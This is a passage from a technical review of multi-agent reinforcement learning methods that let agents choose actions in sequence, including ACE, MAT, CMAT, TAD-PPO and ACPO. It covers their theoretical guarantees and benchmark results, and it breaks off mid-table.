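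Another way is to replace the table with a neural network, which can apply what it learns about one list of choices to similar lists. *Discrete Sequential Prediction of Continuous Actions for Deep RL* (2017) does this for a single agent whose action has several dimensions. Its method, Sequential DQN, chooses one dimension at a time and aims to keep the action values consistent between the original problem and the sequential one. The guarantees for tables don't automatically apply to networks.

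If a nearly optimal policy is enough, the problem can be solved with far fewer states. *Exact Reduction of Huge Action Spaces in General Reinforcement Learning* considers planners that group situations with similar optimal action values. If each value can fall into one of $B$ ranges, a problem with $K$ actions may need up to $B^K$ groups, and for our team $K$ is 9,765,625. If the decision maker makes only two-way choices, each situation has two action values, so $B^2$ groups are enough. The longer horizon makes $B$ larger, but the bound still grows only with the sixth power of $\log K$, and so polynomially in the number of agents. The bound is very loose. With $\gamma = 0.9$, rewards between 0 and 1, and a permitted loss of 0.1, it comes to about $10^{17}$ groups. The theorem also guarantees only that a suitable grouping exists.

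### A horizon $n$ times as long

The effective horizon $1/(1-\gamma)$ is roughly the number of steps over which rewards still matter, which is 100 when $\gamma = 0.99$. For ten agents, $\Gamma(M)$ has a discount factor of $0.99^{1/10}$, or about 0.998995, and an effective horizon of about 995 micro-steps. Both horizons cover about the same real time, but learning guarantees usually depend on the number of steps.

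Li, Cai and colleagues (2021), in *Is Q-Learning Minimax Optimal?*, study Q-learning with a simulator that supplies a fresh sample for every state and action in each round. To estimate all action values to within $\varepsilon$, it needs on the order of

$$\frac{|S||A|}{(1-\gamma)^4\,\varepsilon^2}$$

samples, leaving out logarithmic factors. Ye and colleagues quote this bound to show that Q-learning may need more samples after the rewriting. For our ten agents the table is 1.25 times as large, and the longer horizon contributes a factor of $9.95^4$, or about 9,800. Together they raise the bound about 12,000 times.

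The actual slowdown may be smaller. Li and colleagues show that the fourth power is unavoidable in general by constructing a hard MDP with four states and two actions, but that MDP doesn't have the special form of $\Gamma(M)$, in which most transitions are deterministic and give no reward.

Ye and colleagues argue that the rewriting does not increase the *minimax* sample complexity, the number of samples that the best algorithm needs on the hardest problem. An algorithm designed for joint actions can also run on $\Gamma(M)$ by picking a joint action, entering it one agent at a time, and treating the $n$ micro-steps as a single step. Since the $n$ micro-steps involve only one real interaction, the algorithm needs no more data than before.

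Ye and colleagues say this compression is possible for any MDP, but it preserves the problem only if nothing random happens during the first $n-1$ micro-steps. In an arbitrary MDP, an agent that fixed $n$ actions in advance would have to ignore the intermediate states. The argument holds for $\Gamma(M)$ because its intermediate states contain only the choices just made.

For ordinary MDPs, the minimax limit on the number of samples is on the order of $|S||A|/((1-\gamma)^3\varepsilon^2)$. Li and colleagues note that model-based methods reach it by estimating the transition probabilities from samples and planning with the estimates. In $\Gamma(M)$, a model-based learner already knows what happens at the first $n-1$ micro-steps. It needs data only for the last one, where there are $|S||A|^n$ combinations of state and joint action, the same as in the original problem.

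Q-learning can use this knowledge too. Apart from discounting, the value of a partial list of choices is the largest value among the joint actions that complete it, so we don't need to learn the earlier agents' values from samples. After each real step, we can update the last agent's entry for the joint action just played and then recompute the maxima back to agent 1. For ten agents with five actions each, this takes ten maxima over five numbers.

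With this change, the last agent's entries get exactly the same updates as in Q-learning on joint actions, so the original bound applies again. The earlier agents' entries become an index for finding the best joint action without searching all 9,765,625. Standard Q-learning on $\Gamma(M)$ carries new information back by only one micro-step per update, so a reward can take many visits to affect agent 1's choice.

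### Choosing in turn takes time

Agent 3 can't choose until agents 1 and 2 have finished, however many processors are available. Ye and colleagues measured the effect on training time in StarCraft battles. They compared MAPPO with TAD-PPO, their method that applies PPO to the sequential MDP and then distils the result. With three agents, a training run of one million steps took the following times in seconds:

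| | TAD-PPO | MAPPO | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing actions | 1,694.6 | 434.9 | 3.9 |
| Simulating the battle | 915.4 | 904.5 | 1.01 |
| Updating the policy | 233.7 | 151.9 | 1.54 |
| Total | 2,843.7 | 1,491.3 | 1.91 |

Choosing actions accounts for 93% of the extra time. The simulator runs once per real step under both methods, so the time it takes hardly changes. With ten agents, TAD-PPO took 2.76 times as long as MAPPO overall, so the slowdown grew much more slowly than the number of agents.

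After distillation, the agents act at the same time and the delay disappears. If a team uses its coordination policy directly, its agents must choose one after another at every real step, so it matters whether each agent needs all the earlier choices.

### Which teammates' actions an agent needs

When the team's action value is a sum of terms for pairs of agents, Ding and colleagues prove that agents can ignore some earlier choices without losing optimality. Their theorem compares two graphs. The *coordination graph* has an edge between two agents if they share a term. The *action dependency graph* has an arrow from agent $j$ to agent $i$ if agent $i$ learns $j$'s action before choosing its own. Write $N_d(i)$ for the agents whose actions agent $i$ learns, and $N_c(\{i,\dots,n\})$ for the agents before $i$ that share an edge with agent $i$ or with any agent after it. The theorem requires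 that

$$N_d(i) = N_c(\{i,\dots,n\}) \quad\text{for every agent } i.$$

This is enough when no agent can improve any of its replies. When agent $i$ chooses, the terms that involve it or a later agent depend on no earlier actions except those it knows. The remaining terms depend only on choices already made, so they add the same amount to each of its options. Its best reply is therefore correct whatever the agents it can't see have done. By induction from the last agent back to the first, each reply is the best possible for all the agents still to choose. At agent 1, every agent is still to choose, so the policy achieves the maximum over all joint actions in every state, as the optimality equation requires.

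The savings depend on the graph and the order in which the agents choose. Suppose one central agent interacts with four others, which don't interact with each other, and all five have five actions. If the central agent chooses first, the others need to know only its action, and the table has $5 + 4\times 25 = 105$ entries per state. If the central agent chooses last, it must coordinate with all four others. Each agent then needs to know every earlier choice, and the table has 3,905 entries per state, as many as if all the agents interacted with each other. On a chain of ten agents, the table shrinks from more than 12 million entries per state to 230.

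Finding the order with the fewest dependencies is NP-complete, so no known method solves it efficiently for every graph. Ding and colleagues use a greedy rule that fills the order from last place to first, choosing at each step the agent that minimizes the number of earlier actions to pass on.

The theorem's main weakness is that the graph must describe the action values, which include future rewards as well as immediate ones. Ding and colleagues prove that a graph is valid for every policy if both the reward and the transition probabilities are sums of terms for its edges. Many teams don't meet the condition on transition probabilities. When several robots move independently, for example, their movement probabilities multiply rather than add, and future values can then link robots that never affect the same immediate reward.

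Ding and colleagues first tested one-step games in which the agents formed a star, a ring, a tree or a mesh, with payoffs designed to create several equilibria. Agents reached the optimum whether they saw all earlier actions or only those required by the theorem, but each learning step took longer when they saw all of them. Agents that saw no actions often ended in a worse equilibrium.

The benefit was smaller in a simulated network of nine traffic lights. Adding either kind of dependency to QMIX and MAPPO sped up learning but improved the final result only marginally. Ding and colleagues suggest the improvement was small because each light saw only its own intersection. In a hard StarCraft battle, QMIX with a few dependencies did better than plain QMIX, but QMIX with all of them did worse, perhaps because it needed more samples. Ding and colleagues had to make up the coordination graph for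 this battle, so the theorem doesn't explain the improvement.

*Action-Graph Policies* (2026) presents a method meant to avoid the waiting altogether by having all agents choose at once. The method learns a graph with a node for every action available to each agent and edges for the dependencies between actions. Each agent uses information from this graph to choose actions that go well together, but it can't see which action a teammate has just picked at random.

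### Structure that removes the exponential cost

If the action value is a sum with one term per agent, finding the best joint action takes 50 evaluations instead of 9,765,625. Tkachuk, Bakhtiari and colleagues (2023) build a complete planning method on this in *Efficient Planning in Combinatorial Action Spaces*. They assume that every policy's action values are a weighted sum of $d$ known features, each of which is a sum over agents. The planner uses a simulator that it can restart only from states it has already visited.

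Besides choosing good actions, the planner has to know whether its data are varied enough to predict the value of every joint action. Checking them all would take exponential time. Tkachuk and colleagues instead fix a default joint action and check only those that differ from it in at most one agent's choice. For ten agents with five actions each, there are 41 of these. Because the features add up across agents, the planner can reconstruct the features of any other joint action from these 41:

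$$\phi(s,\mathbf{a}) = \sum_{i=1}^{n}\phi(s,a_i,\bar a_{-i}) - (n-1)\,\phi(s,\bar{\mathbf{a}}),$$

where $\bar{\mathbf{a}}$ is the default joint action and $\bar a_{-i}$ is the part of it that belongs to everyone except agent $i$. If the planner's error is at most $\eta$ for each joint action it checks, it is at most $(2n-1)\eta$ for all the others, or $19\eta$ for ten agents.

To come within $\kappa$ of the optimal value, the method needs on the order of

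$$\frac{n^2 d^3}{\kappa^2(1-\gamma)^8}$$

simulator calls, up to logarithmic factors. Its computing time is polynomial in the total number of individual actions, and neither figure depends on the number of states. An earlier method that checks every joint action needs fewer calls by a factor of $n^2$, but its computing time grows with the number of joint actions. Polynomial does not mean practical here, since with $\gamma = 0.99$ the last factor alone is $10^{16}$.

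Tkachuk and colleagues' other main result allows any features, not only those with one term per agent, provided that the planner can quickly find the best joint action for given weights. With $d$ features, the planner then needs at most $2d$ such searches to check its data in a state. For example, if ten agents form a chain and their values are sums over neighbouring pairs, the planner can find the best joint action by working backwards through nine tables of 25 numbers.

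These methods keep the state whole. *Scalable Planning in Multi-Agent MDPs* (Sahabandu, Niu and colleagues, 2021) also splits up the state, so that each agent's policy depends only on its own state and the environment's. The paper defines $\delta$ as the largest change that the other agents can make to the probabilities of one agent's next state. It also assumes that rewards never fall when another agent contributes and that contributions have diminishing returns. For example, a second robot watching the same area adds less than the first.

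Under these assumptions, their algorithm improves one agent's policy at a time, and its running time is polynomial in the number of agents. If $\delta = 0$, a joint policy that no single agent can improve earns at least half of the optimum, and the guarantee weakens as $\delta$ grows. In simulations, the algorithm reached on average 95% of the optimum in a task with several robots and 99% in a patrolling task, in 10 to 20% of the time an exact method took.

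Assuming diminishing returns excludes games like the one with nine outcomes, where the second agent's switch is worth far more than the first's when the agents move from (1, 1) to (0, 0).

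## How well does it work when agents pass on their choices as they act?

A team with a central controller or fast communication can use its coordination policy without distillation. Several methods do this with neural networks, and most beat separate policies in their own tests. But they usually also give each agent its teammates' observations, so not all of the improvement comes from passing on choices.

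### ACE: trying out each next action

In 2022, Li and colleagues applied Q-learning to the sequential MDP with ACE, the method that discounts at every micro-step. ACE learns a value $V(s,a_1,\dots,a_k)$ for each list of choices made so far. To choose for the next agent, it adds each of that agent's actions to the list in turn and keeps the one that gives the highest value:

$$a_{k+1} = \arg\max_{a} V(s,a_1,\dots,a_k,a).$$

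This takes no trials in the environment, because adding an action to the list has a known effect.

ACE trains on the best value that the next agent can reach, so once it has learned a good reply, the mistakes later agents make while exploring don't count against earlier agents. Q-learning's convergence guarantee applies when values are stored in a table, but not when they are estimated by a neural network, as in ACE.

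For ten agents with five actions each, ACE evaluates 50 lists of choices per real step. To reduce computation, its network turns each unit on the map and each action into a vector of numbers only once per real step. It then represents each list by adding the action vectors to the vectors of the units they affect, so only the final layers have to run for every list. If agent 1 decides to attack enemy 3, ACE adds one vector to agent 1's and another to enemy 3's, so agent 2's choice can take the attack into account.

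Li and colleagues first tested ACE on a harder version of Bertsekas's spiders and fly problem, in which two spiders must corner a fly that avoids them. On a seven-by-seven grid, ACE took an average of 0.07 more steps than the best possible policy. Three value decomposition methods, VDN, QMIX and QTRAN, took 0.87 to 1.02 more steps than the best possible policy. ACE needed about 1.0 million samples to learn to catch the fly reliably within ten steps, while the others needed 1.7 to 2.0 million.

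The main test was the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, in which each agent controls one unit in a battle against the game's built-in opponent. On eight of the harder maps, with five training runs each, ACE reached a 100% win rate on almost all of them and beat tuned versions of QMIX and MAPPO. ACE uses the observations of all units, so Li and colleagues also ran these two methods with shared observations. In two football scenarios, ACE had an even larger lead over two other value decomposition methods.

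When Li and colleagues removed the vectors that mark an action's target, ACE still did much better than QMIX on two maps. They credit the sequential choices, but the rest of ACE's network also differs from QMIX's, and that may explain part of the advantage.

ACE's agents could also fight battles of other sizes without further training. After learning with five marines against six, they won about 40% of battles with eight against nine. Five marines do best when they all fire at one enemy, which they can kill at once. Eight marines waste shots that way and should split their fire between two enemies, but the transferred agents kept firing at one.

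### The Multi-Agent Transformer

*Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning is A Sequence Modeling Problem* (Wen, Kuba and colleagues, 2022) introduced the Multi-Agent Transformer (MAT). A transformer is the kind of neural network behind current language models, which generate text piece by piece, with each piece depending on the earlier ones. MAT generates the team's actions in the same way.

The advantage identity behind HAPPO justifies having agents pass on their choices. It states that the joint action's advantage is the sum of the agents' individual advantages, each computed given the choices of the agents before it. Agent $k$'s advantage is $Q(s,a_{1:k}) - Q(s,a_{1:k-1})$, the change in the team's expected return when it chooses its action, so the intermediate terms cancel in the sum. If each agent in turn picks an action with a positive advantage, the joint action is better than the current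 policy's average. Each agent always has an action whose advantage is not negative, because its advantages average to zero under its own policy.

An agent's advantage depends on how later agents currently reply, so maximising each agent's own advantage isn't equivalent in general to maximising the joint advantage, although Wen and colleagues also say that it is. At (1, 1) in the game with nine outcomes, HAPPO's agents stay there because agent 1's switch to 0 has a negative advantage. In MAT, agent 2 can learn to answer a 0 with 0, and agent 1's switch then has an advantage of 5 by itself.

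MAT's encoder reads all agents' observations and estimates the value of the situation. Its decoder draws actions one agent at a time, taking the actions already drawn as input. During training, MAT can process all agents at once because the recorded data already contain everyone's actions. For each agent, a mask hides the actions of later agents. HAPPO instead updates agents one by one, which takes longer for large teams.

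Wen and colleagues say that MAT inherits HAPPO's guarantees that the team's return never falls and that training ends at a Nash equilibrium if the order of agents changes at every iteration. They argue by analogy and don't prove the guarantees for MAT's own objective. Even if the guarantees hold, the equilibrium can be poor, such as (1, 1) when agent 2 chooses 1 whatever agent 1 chooses.

The table shows some of their StarCraft results. MAT-Dec keeps MAT's encoder but gives each agent a separate policy. The last row is an average over all 15 maps.

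| Win rate (%) | MAT | MAT-Dec | MAPPO | HAPPO | QMIX |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 marines against 6 | 90.6 | 83.1 | 88.2 | 73.8 | 75.8 |
| 27 marines against 30 | 100.0 | 95.3 | 93.1 | 0.0 | 39.2 |
| MMM2 (mixed units) | 93.8 | 91.2 | 81.8 | 0.3 | 88.3 |
| Average of 15 maps | 98.6 | 94.8 | 92.7 | 64.6 | 80.7 |

MAT-Dec keeps about a third of MAT's lead over MAPPO. The remaining gap of about four points between MAT and MAT-Dec is an upper estimate of how much passing on choices helped, because MAT's agents also use each other's observations when they act. MAT reached 100% on 11 of the 15 maps, so the benchmark leaves little room to tell later methods apart.

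MAT also adapted well to new battles. After training on eight other maps, it needed only 10% of the usual data to win 71% of battles with 27 marines against 30. MAPPO won 27% after the same training, and MAT won less than 1% without the training on other maps. With five marines against six, MAPPO did slightly better than MAT.

### A standard algorithm with an ordinary network

ACE and MAT use networks designed for teams. Aso-Mollar and Onaindia instead ran PPO on the sequential MDP with an ordinary fully connected network. Their supervisor takes "meta-actions" such as "assign $a_2$", and each one fills the next agent's slot in the "meta-state".

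The experiments used three grid tasks. In Switch, agents must pass through a narrow corridor to reach opposite ends. In TrafficJunction, cars must cross a junction without colliding, and in Combat, agents fight a computer-controlled team. Five models were trained for each task, and each model was run 20 times.

| Task | Best reward in 100 runs | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| Switch, 2 agents | 5 | 2.6 |
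| Switch, 4 agents | 5 | −5.0 |
| TrafficJunction, 4 cars | −0.34 | −1,860 |
| TrafficJunction, 10 cars | −0.92 | −2,798 |
| Combat, 5 agents | 0 | −10.3 |
| Combat, 7 agents | 0 | −15.7 |

Aso-Mollar and Onaindia call the results excellent because the best run in each task matched the optimum. The averages are much worse. Each collision carries a penalty of 10, so the team of four cars averaged more than two collision penalties per real step. Aso-Mollar and Onaindia concede that the traffic results are poor and suspect that their approach favours tasks in which agents can act independently.

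The sequential MDP itself has no such bias, so training is probably the cause. The network's input represents each slot with a single number, which makes unrelated actions look as if they had a natural order. The discount may also have been too strong. If PPO applied the stated 0.99 at every micro-step, a reward at the end of the best four-agent Switch run, after 264 assignments, was discounted to 7% of its value. Discounting once per real step would have left 52%. Aso-Mollar and Onaindia didn't compare their method with any other algorithm, so we can't tell whether separate policies or a controller that chose joint actions would have done better.

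### Why the order can matter after all

Every order of agents allows the same optimum, but some orders make it easier to learn. Zhao, Gao and Li (2026), in *Bridging MARL to SARL*, use this game to show how MAT can fail:

| | Agent 2 picks A | Agent 2 picks B |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 picks A** | 1 | 0 |
| **Agent 1 picks B** | −100 | 100 |

Suppose agent 1 chooses first and agent 2 still replies at random. A then earns 0.5 on average and B earns 0, so agent 1 starts to prefer A. After a few unlucky trials, it may stop trying B before agent 2 has learned the right reply. If agent 2 chooses first and agent 1 replies at random, B earns 50 on average and A earns −49.5, so training moves directly toward (B, B).

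Zhao and colleagues partly blame MAT's use of the joint advantage to train every agent, because that advantage includes the effects of later agents' actions. But before PPO's clipping, those effects add noise to the gradient, not bias. Averaging over the later agents' choices leaves the agent's own advantage plus a term that doesn't depend on its action. The danger comes from small samples, since with exact gradients and a uniform start, the team would reach (B, B) even if agent 1 chose first. Agent 2's reply to B improves much faster than agent 1 turns away from B.

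Experimental results differ on how much the order matters. ACE did about equally well on two StarCraft maps whether Li and colleagues shuffled the agents or sorted them by type and location. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found in *PMAT* that learning the order helped. Their extension of MAT gives each agent a score $z_i$ and picks which agent chooses first, with probability proportional to $e^{z_i}$. It then picks the next from the remaining agents in the same way. In one of their football examples, the player with a clear shot chooses first and decides to shoot, and a teammate then decides to pass the ball.

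PMAT beat MAT by 99.4% to 97.5% with ten marines against eleven, and by 85.0% to 75.0% on MMM2, where the units differ more. A version of MAT with a fully random order was less stable in some tasks and did worse than PMAT in every task shown, although MAT's equilibrium argument requires changing the order. In *AOAD-MAT*, Takayama and Fujita (2025) have the network predict which agent acts next along with each action, and they also report better results than MAT.

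These gains are smaller than some of the differences between papers' scores for the same method on the same map. On MMM2, Wen and colleagues report 93.8% for MAT and 0.3% for HAPPO, while Hu and colleagues report 75.0% and 61.9%. With ten marines against eleven, MAPPO scores 19 points higher than HAPPO in the earlier paper and 18 points lower in the later one. We therefore can't determine which method is best by comparing scores from different papers.

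### A shared plan instead of a list of choices

Zhao and colleagues remove the order altogether in their Consensus Multi-Agent Transformer (CMAT). An encoder compresses all agents' observations into one vector, in a way that doesn't depend on their order. A decoder refines the vector several times to produce a "consensus" $c$, which every agent receives. The agents then choose simultaneously:

$$\pi(\mathbf{a}\mid s) = \prod_{i=1}^{n}\pi_i(a_i\mid s,c),\qquad c=\mu(s).$$

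We can think of $\mu$ as a leader who picks a plan, and of the agents as followers. Single-agent PPO trains them together.

Because $c$ is a fixed function of the state, the joint policy in each state is a product of separate policies. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that, unlike MAT, CMAT therefore can't make agents' random choices depend on each other within a state. The leader could create this dependence by picking $c$ at random, for example by tossing a coin between two plans, but the researchers leave that to future work because it makes training less stable.

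CMAT can also get stuck in the same way as other separate policies. Suppose the team plays (A, A) in the game above, and the agents shift small probabilities $x$ and $y$ to B. The expected reward becomes

$$1 - 101x - y + 201xy,$$

which is below 1 for all small shifts. It makes no difference whether a shift comes from the consensus or from the agents' own policies.

Zhao and colleagues argue, in an appendix on the random-consensus version, that the followers' training converges to the global optimum for any fixed consensus. They start from the result that policy gradient methods reach a Nash equilibrium when agents share a reward. They then say that such an equilibrium is optimal if best responses are unique, and that when there are several, the consensus determines which one the agents pick.

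Their own game is a counterexample. Each agent's only best response to A is A, and its only best response to B is B, yet (A, A) is an equilibrium that earns 1 instead of 100. The consensus doesn't help because there is no tie to break. The argument would work if the game had only one equilibrium, since the best joint action is always an equilibrium.

The argument still fails if the leader and the followers take turns improving. If the followers play (A, A) under every consensus, the leader gains nothing by choosing a different consensus, and no follower gains by switching alone. The appendix assumes that the followers find their best joint policy at each turn, but followers who could do that could solve the original problem without a leader. In the main text, Zhao and colleagues don't claim that CMAT itself is guaranteed to reach the global optimum.

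They also bound the loss of a policy that treats the team's action value as a sum of one term per agent, given the consensus. Their game has only one state, so the consensus is constant and the closest sum is wrong by 50.25 in every cell. This sum is highest when agent 1 plays A and agent 2 plays B, which earns 0. The bound permits this because it allows a loss of 100.5 even with $\gamma = 0$.

In nine StarCraft, football and robot-control tasks with five training runs each, CMAT nevertheless beat MAT, PMAT, MAPPO and HAPPO in most cases. It came first in all nine after a second phase that started from a trained network and trained only the consensus or only the agents' policies. The other methods had no equivalent phase. CMAT's agents never receive each other's choices, so its results suggest that performance on these benchmarks depends more on shared observations and network design than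 on passing choices along.

### What the methods need at run time

| Method | Input when choosing | Steps in sequence for $n$ agents | Order of agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACE | All observations and earlier choices | $n$ choices | Any |
| MAT | All observations and earlier choices | $n$ decoder passes | Any, though it may affect learning |
| Supervisor | State and earlier choices | $n$ network passes | Fixed |
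| CMAT | All observations | $n$ decoder passes by default, then all agents act | None |

CMAT does not make agents choose their actions in order, but they still have to wait because each refinement of the consensus needs the previous one. By default, CMAT makes as many refinements as there are agents. Zhao and colleagues found that fewer refinements could leave the consensus incomplete, while more made training harder.

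Communication can take longer than computation. Suppose ten agents run on separate machines and each message takes 20 milliseconds. Passing a list of choices from agent to agent takes nine messages in a row, or 180 milliseconds. A central controller needs one round of observations and one round of commands, or 40 milliseconds plus computing time, but the whole team then depends on it. If all agents see the same state, they can avoid messages by running the same policy with shared random numbers. The StarCraft and football simulators wait for the team's actions, so the scores above include no penalty for delay.

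Central control is most natural where one operator already sees the whole system. Zhao and colleagues give ride-hailing, traffic lights and warehouse robots as examples. They also cite Triple-BERT, a 2026 method that treats ride-hailing dispatch as a single-agent problem but scores all assignments at once instead of choosing for one vehicle at a time. The 2026 work on recovery control in replicated systems does choose actions one agent at a time.

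The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) links MAT to AI agents built on transformers. Their architectures are similar, but for the reduction to apply to a team of language models that read each other's messages, the models would also need to see the same context, share one reward, and wait until all of them had chosen before any action took effect.

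## How well does it work when each agent must act on its own?

Two systems use the sequential MDP to train agents that can't tell each other their choices while they act. TAD-PPO (2022) trains a coordination policy and then distils it into separate policies. ACPO (2026) needs no distillation. Its agents use the probabilities of their teammates' actions, which they can compute themselves, and are never told which actions were picked, even during training.

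### How TAD-PPO reads earlier choices

Ye and colleagues built TAD-PPO on MAPPO's code and kept most of its settings. Each agent's network contains a gated recurrent unit (GRU), which condenses the agent's observations so far into one vector. All agents share weights, and each receives its own identity number as an extra input.

During training, agent $i$ also sees the actions that agents 1 to $i-1$ have just chosen. Later agents have longer lists to read, so the network uses attention, the mechanism at the core of transformers. The agent's GRU vector produces a query $q$, and each earlier action $a_j$ produces a key $k_j$ and a value $v_j$. The network then takes a weighted average of the values:

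$$\sum_{j<i} w_j v_j,\qquad w_j = \frac{e^{\,q\cdot k_j/\sqrt{d}}}{\sum_{l<i} e^{\,q\cdot k_l/\sqrt{d}}},$$

where $d$ is the length of the key vectors. The result has the same size however many agents have already chosen, and training can learn to give more weight to the teammates whose actions matter most. TAD-PPO computes three or four such averages side by side, from vectors of only four to eight numbers. The critic has an attention module of its own.

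Agents in ACE and MAT receive their teammates' observations as well as their actions. TAD-PPO's agents receive only the actions, so its results are better evidence of the value of sharing actions. An action can still reveal something about what a teammate has seen.

To distil the coordination policy, Ye and colleagues add a second policy output that depends only on the agent's own history. This output reuses the GRU and learns to imitate the coordination policy by minimising the KL divergence between the two. After training, each agent drops the attention module and acts alone.

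### Ten payoff tables

In the first experiment, two agents see which of ten five-by-five payoff tables they face, choose one action each, and the game ends. The best cell in every table pays 10, so a perfect policy scores 100 in total. Ye and colleagues designed five of the tables to contain difficult equilibria and drew the other five at random. This is one of the designed tables:

| | Agent 2 picks 1 | Agent 2 picks 2 | Agent 2 picks 3 | Agent 2 picks 4 | Agent 2 picks 5 |
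|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 picks 1** | −20 | −15 | −10 | −5 | 6 |
| **Agent 1 picks 2** | −20 | −15 | −10 | 7 | 5 |
| **Agent 1 picks 3** | −20 | −15 | 8 | 6 | 4 |
| **Agent 1 picks 4** | −20 | 9 | 7 | 5 | 3 |
| **Agent 1 picks 5** | 10 | 8 | 6 | 4 | 2 |

The diagonal from the top right to the bottom left contains five equilibria, with rewards of 6, 7, 8, 9 and 10. To get from 6 to 7, both agents must move. If only agent 1 moves, they get 5, and if only agent 2 moves, they get −5. In the sequential MDP, agent 2's best replies make agent 1's five actions worth 6, 7, 8, 9 and 10, so agent 1 can move to a better action without first passing through a worse one.

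TAD-PPO reached the full 100. None of the six methods Ye and colleagues compared it with (VDN, QMIX, QTRAN, QPLEX, MAPPO and HAPPO) solved all ten tables. This small experiment tests the theory more directly than any of the larger ones, because both agents see everything and we know the optimum.

It is a weaker test of distillation, because Ye and colleagues use it to demonstrate the coordination policy. Another of their tables is a checkerboard with a reward of 10 in 13 cells and −10 in the other 12. A coordination policy can get 10 every time by having agent 1 pick any action at random and agent 2 pick at random among the responses that give 10. Separate policies that imitate this policy would get only 0.4 on average. Distillation works on this table only if training happens to reach a policy that separate agents can reproduce.

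Ye and colleagues say that TAD-PPO can in theory learn an optimal policy in any finite MMDP. The proofs apply to particular versions of PPO and don't cover the recurrent networks or the imitation loss used in the experiments.

### StarCraft and football

Ye and colleagues next compared TAD-PPO with MAPPO and HAPPO on 14 maps of the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge and one map of their own, with three training runs for each method. They single out six maps: their own, an easy one, and four that the benchmark classes as super hard. TAD-PPO beat MAPPO on four of the six and HAPPO on five. They state in an appendix that it beat both methods on all the super hard maps, but two of its four wins over MAPPO were on the easy map and their own, so it beat MAPPO on at most two of the super hard ones.

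On the easy map 1c3s5z, MAPPO settled on a poor joint policy, while TAD-PPO and HAPPO won nearly every battle. TAD-PPO learned faster on three of the five easy maps. On the maps in the middle category, TAD-PPO and MAPPO ended up about equal, which Ye and colleagues attribute to the lack of obvious local optima there. HAPPO did badly on most of the hardest maps, but its agents couldn't share weights, which slows learning whether or not the team gets stuck in a poor equilibrium.

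The new map is designed to have a suboptimal equilibrium. The team controls three Hydralisks, which shoot from a distance, and faces three enemy Hydralisks, a weak Zergling and a Baneling, which explodes and damages everything nearby. The team can prevent the explosion only if all three units fire at the Baneling, but the Zergling is closer. If all three are firing at the Zergling and only one switches to the Baneling, the Baneling still explodes and the Zergling lives longer, so no unit gains by switching alone. MAPPO stayed in this equilibrium, while TAD-PPO left it after about four million steps.

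The football experiments used three short attacking drills, with two, three and four players. Ye and colleagues claim a clear advantage for TAD-PPO over MAPPO only in the hardest drill, a four-player counterattack. HAPPO matched TAD-PPO in the three-player drill and failed in the other two.

Distillation caused little loss of performance in either benchmark. Ye and colleagues describe the separate policies' results as similar to those of the coordination policy, though they show this with learning curves and don't quantify the difference. With three runs per method, a small loss would be hard to see.

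The loss can be larger if the teacher has to reproduce several ways of coordinating. Lee and colleagues studied this for agents that learn from recorded behaviour. Their method first groups the recorded joint actions and assigns each group its own region of the teacher's random input, so that similar inputs no longer lead to incompatible plans. This improved the teacher and helped most on datasets with varied joint behaviour. But it can't remove what they call the product-projection gap, the part of a joint policy that no set of separate policies can express.

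### ACPO: probabilities instead of actions

TAD-PPO needs a coordination policy to control the team during training. Matsunaga and colleagues argue that this is impractical for many large systems and want the agents to act separately in training too. To do this, agent 2 uses the shared state $s$ and a copy of agent 1's policy to compute agent 1's action probabilities, $\varphi_1$. Agent 3 can compute $\varphi_1$ and $\varphi_2$, and so on. No agent models the agents after it, so none has to reason about how others model its reasoning.

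ACPO treats these probabilities as part of the state. When agent $i$ is about to choose, the state is $(s,\varphi_1,\dots,\varphi_{i-1})$. The agent's "action" is a whole probability distribution $\varphi_i$, and choosing it leads with certainty to $(s,\varphi_1,\dots,\varphi_i)$. After the last agent has chosen, the reward is the average over everything the agents might draw:

$$r(s,\varphi_1,\dots,\varphi_n)=\sum_{\mathbf a}\varphi_1(a_1)\cdots\varphi_n(a_n)\,r(s,\mathbf a).$$

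The next state is drawn from the same average of the transition probabilities, and the discount factor is again $\gamma'=\gamma^{1/n}$. Matsunaga and colleagues call the result the Agent-Chained Belief MDP because the probabilities represent each agent's beliefs about the choices made before its own.

Every agent has its own value function, and each function except the last learns from the next one in the chain:

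$$Q_i(s,\varphi_1,\dots,\varphi_i)=\gamma'\,Q_{i+1}(s,\varphi_1,\dots,\varphi_{i+1})\quad\text{for } i<n,$$

where $\varphi_{i+1}$ is the distribution that agent $i+1$ picks in response. The last agent's value is the reward plus $\gamma'$ times the expected value for agent 1 in the next real state. A distribution is therefore worth more to agent 1 if later agents respond well to it.

The main theorem gives the gradient of the team's expected reward $J$ as a sum with one term per agent:

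$$\nabla J=\frac{1}{(\gamma')^{n-1}}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbb E\Big[\nabla\log\pi_i(\varphi_i\mid s,\varphi_1,\dots,\varphi_{i-1})\;Q_i(s,\varphi_1,\dots,\varphi_i)\Big].$$

The proof applies the single-agent policy gradient theorem to the belief MDP and groups the terms by which agent is acting. The constant factor is the same as in the value theorem. Each agent can compute its own term from its own value function, so all agents can update at once, unlike HAPPO's agents, and their combined update is one step along the team's gradient.

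The formula assumes that agent $i$ picks $\varphi_i$ at random from many possible distributions. An ordinary policy network produces a single $\varphi_i$ for each input, as it must, because agent 2 couldn't compute a distribution that agent 1 had drawn in private. The PPO version of ACPO therefore uses the probability of the action the agent took, which changes the gradient.

### Does ACPO find the optimum from any start?

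Matsunaga and colleagues say that ACPO reaches the best joint policy from any starting point in their three-by-three game, where the agents earn 5, 10 or 20 for matching on A, B or C and lose 20 for a mismatch. Their Appendix C supports the claim with two rounds of policy iteration over deterministic choices. If agent 1 plays each action with probability 0 or 1, knowing its probabilities is the same as knowing its action, so the calculation is ordinary policy iteration on the sequential MDP, which finds (C, C).

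The convergence proof in Appendix F (Theorem F.4) also covers only policy iteration, so it requires the full, exponentially large table of the sequential MDP.

Gradient steps behave differently. Suppose the team plays (A, A) and agent 1 shifts probability $\varepsilon$ to C. Agent 2 knows $\varepsilon$ but not what agent 1 has drawn. If it stays with A, the team earns $5(1-\varepsilon)-20\varepsilon=5-25\varepsilon$ on average. If it switches to C, the team earns $-20(1-\varepsilon)+20\varepsilon=-20+40\varepsilon$. Even a perfect reply is therefore worth only

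$$\max(5-25\varepsilon,\;-20+40\varepsilon).$$

| Probability that agent 1 plays C | 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
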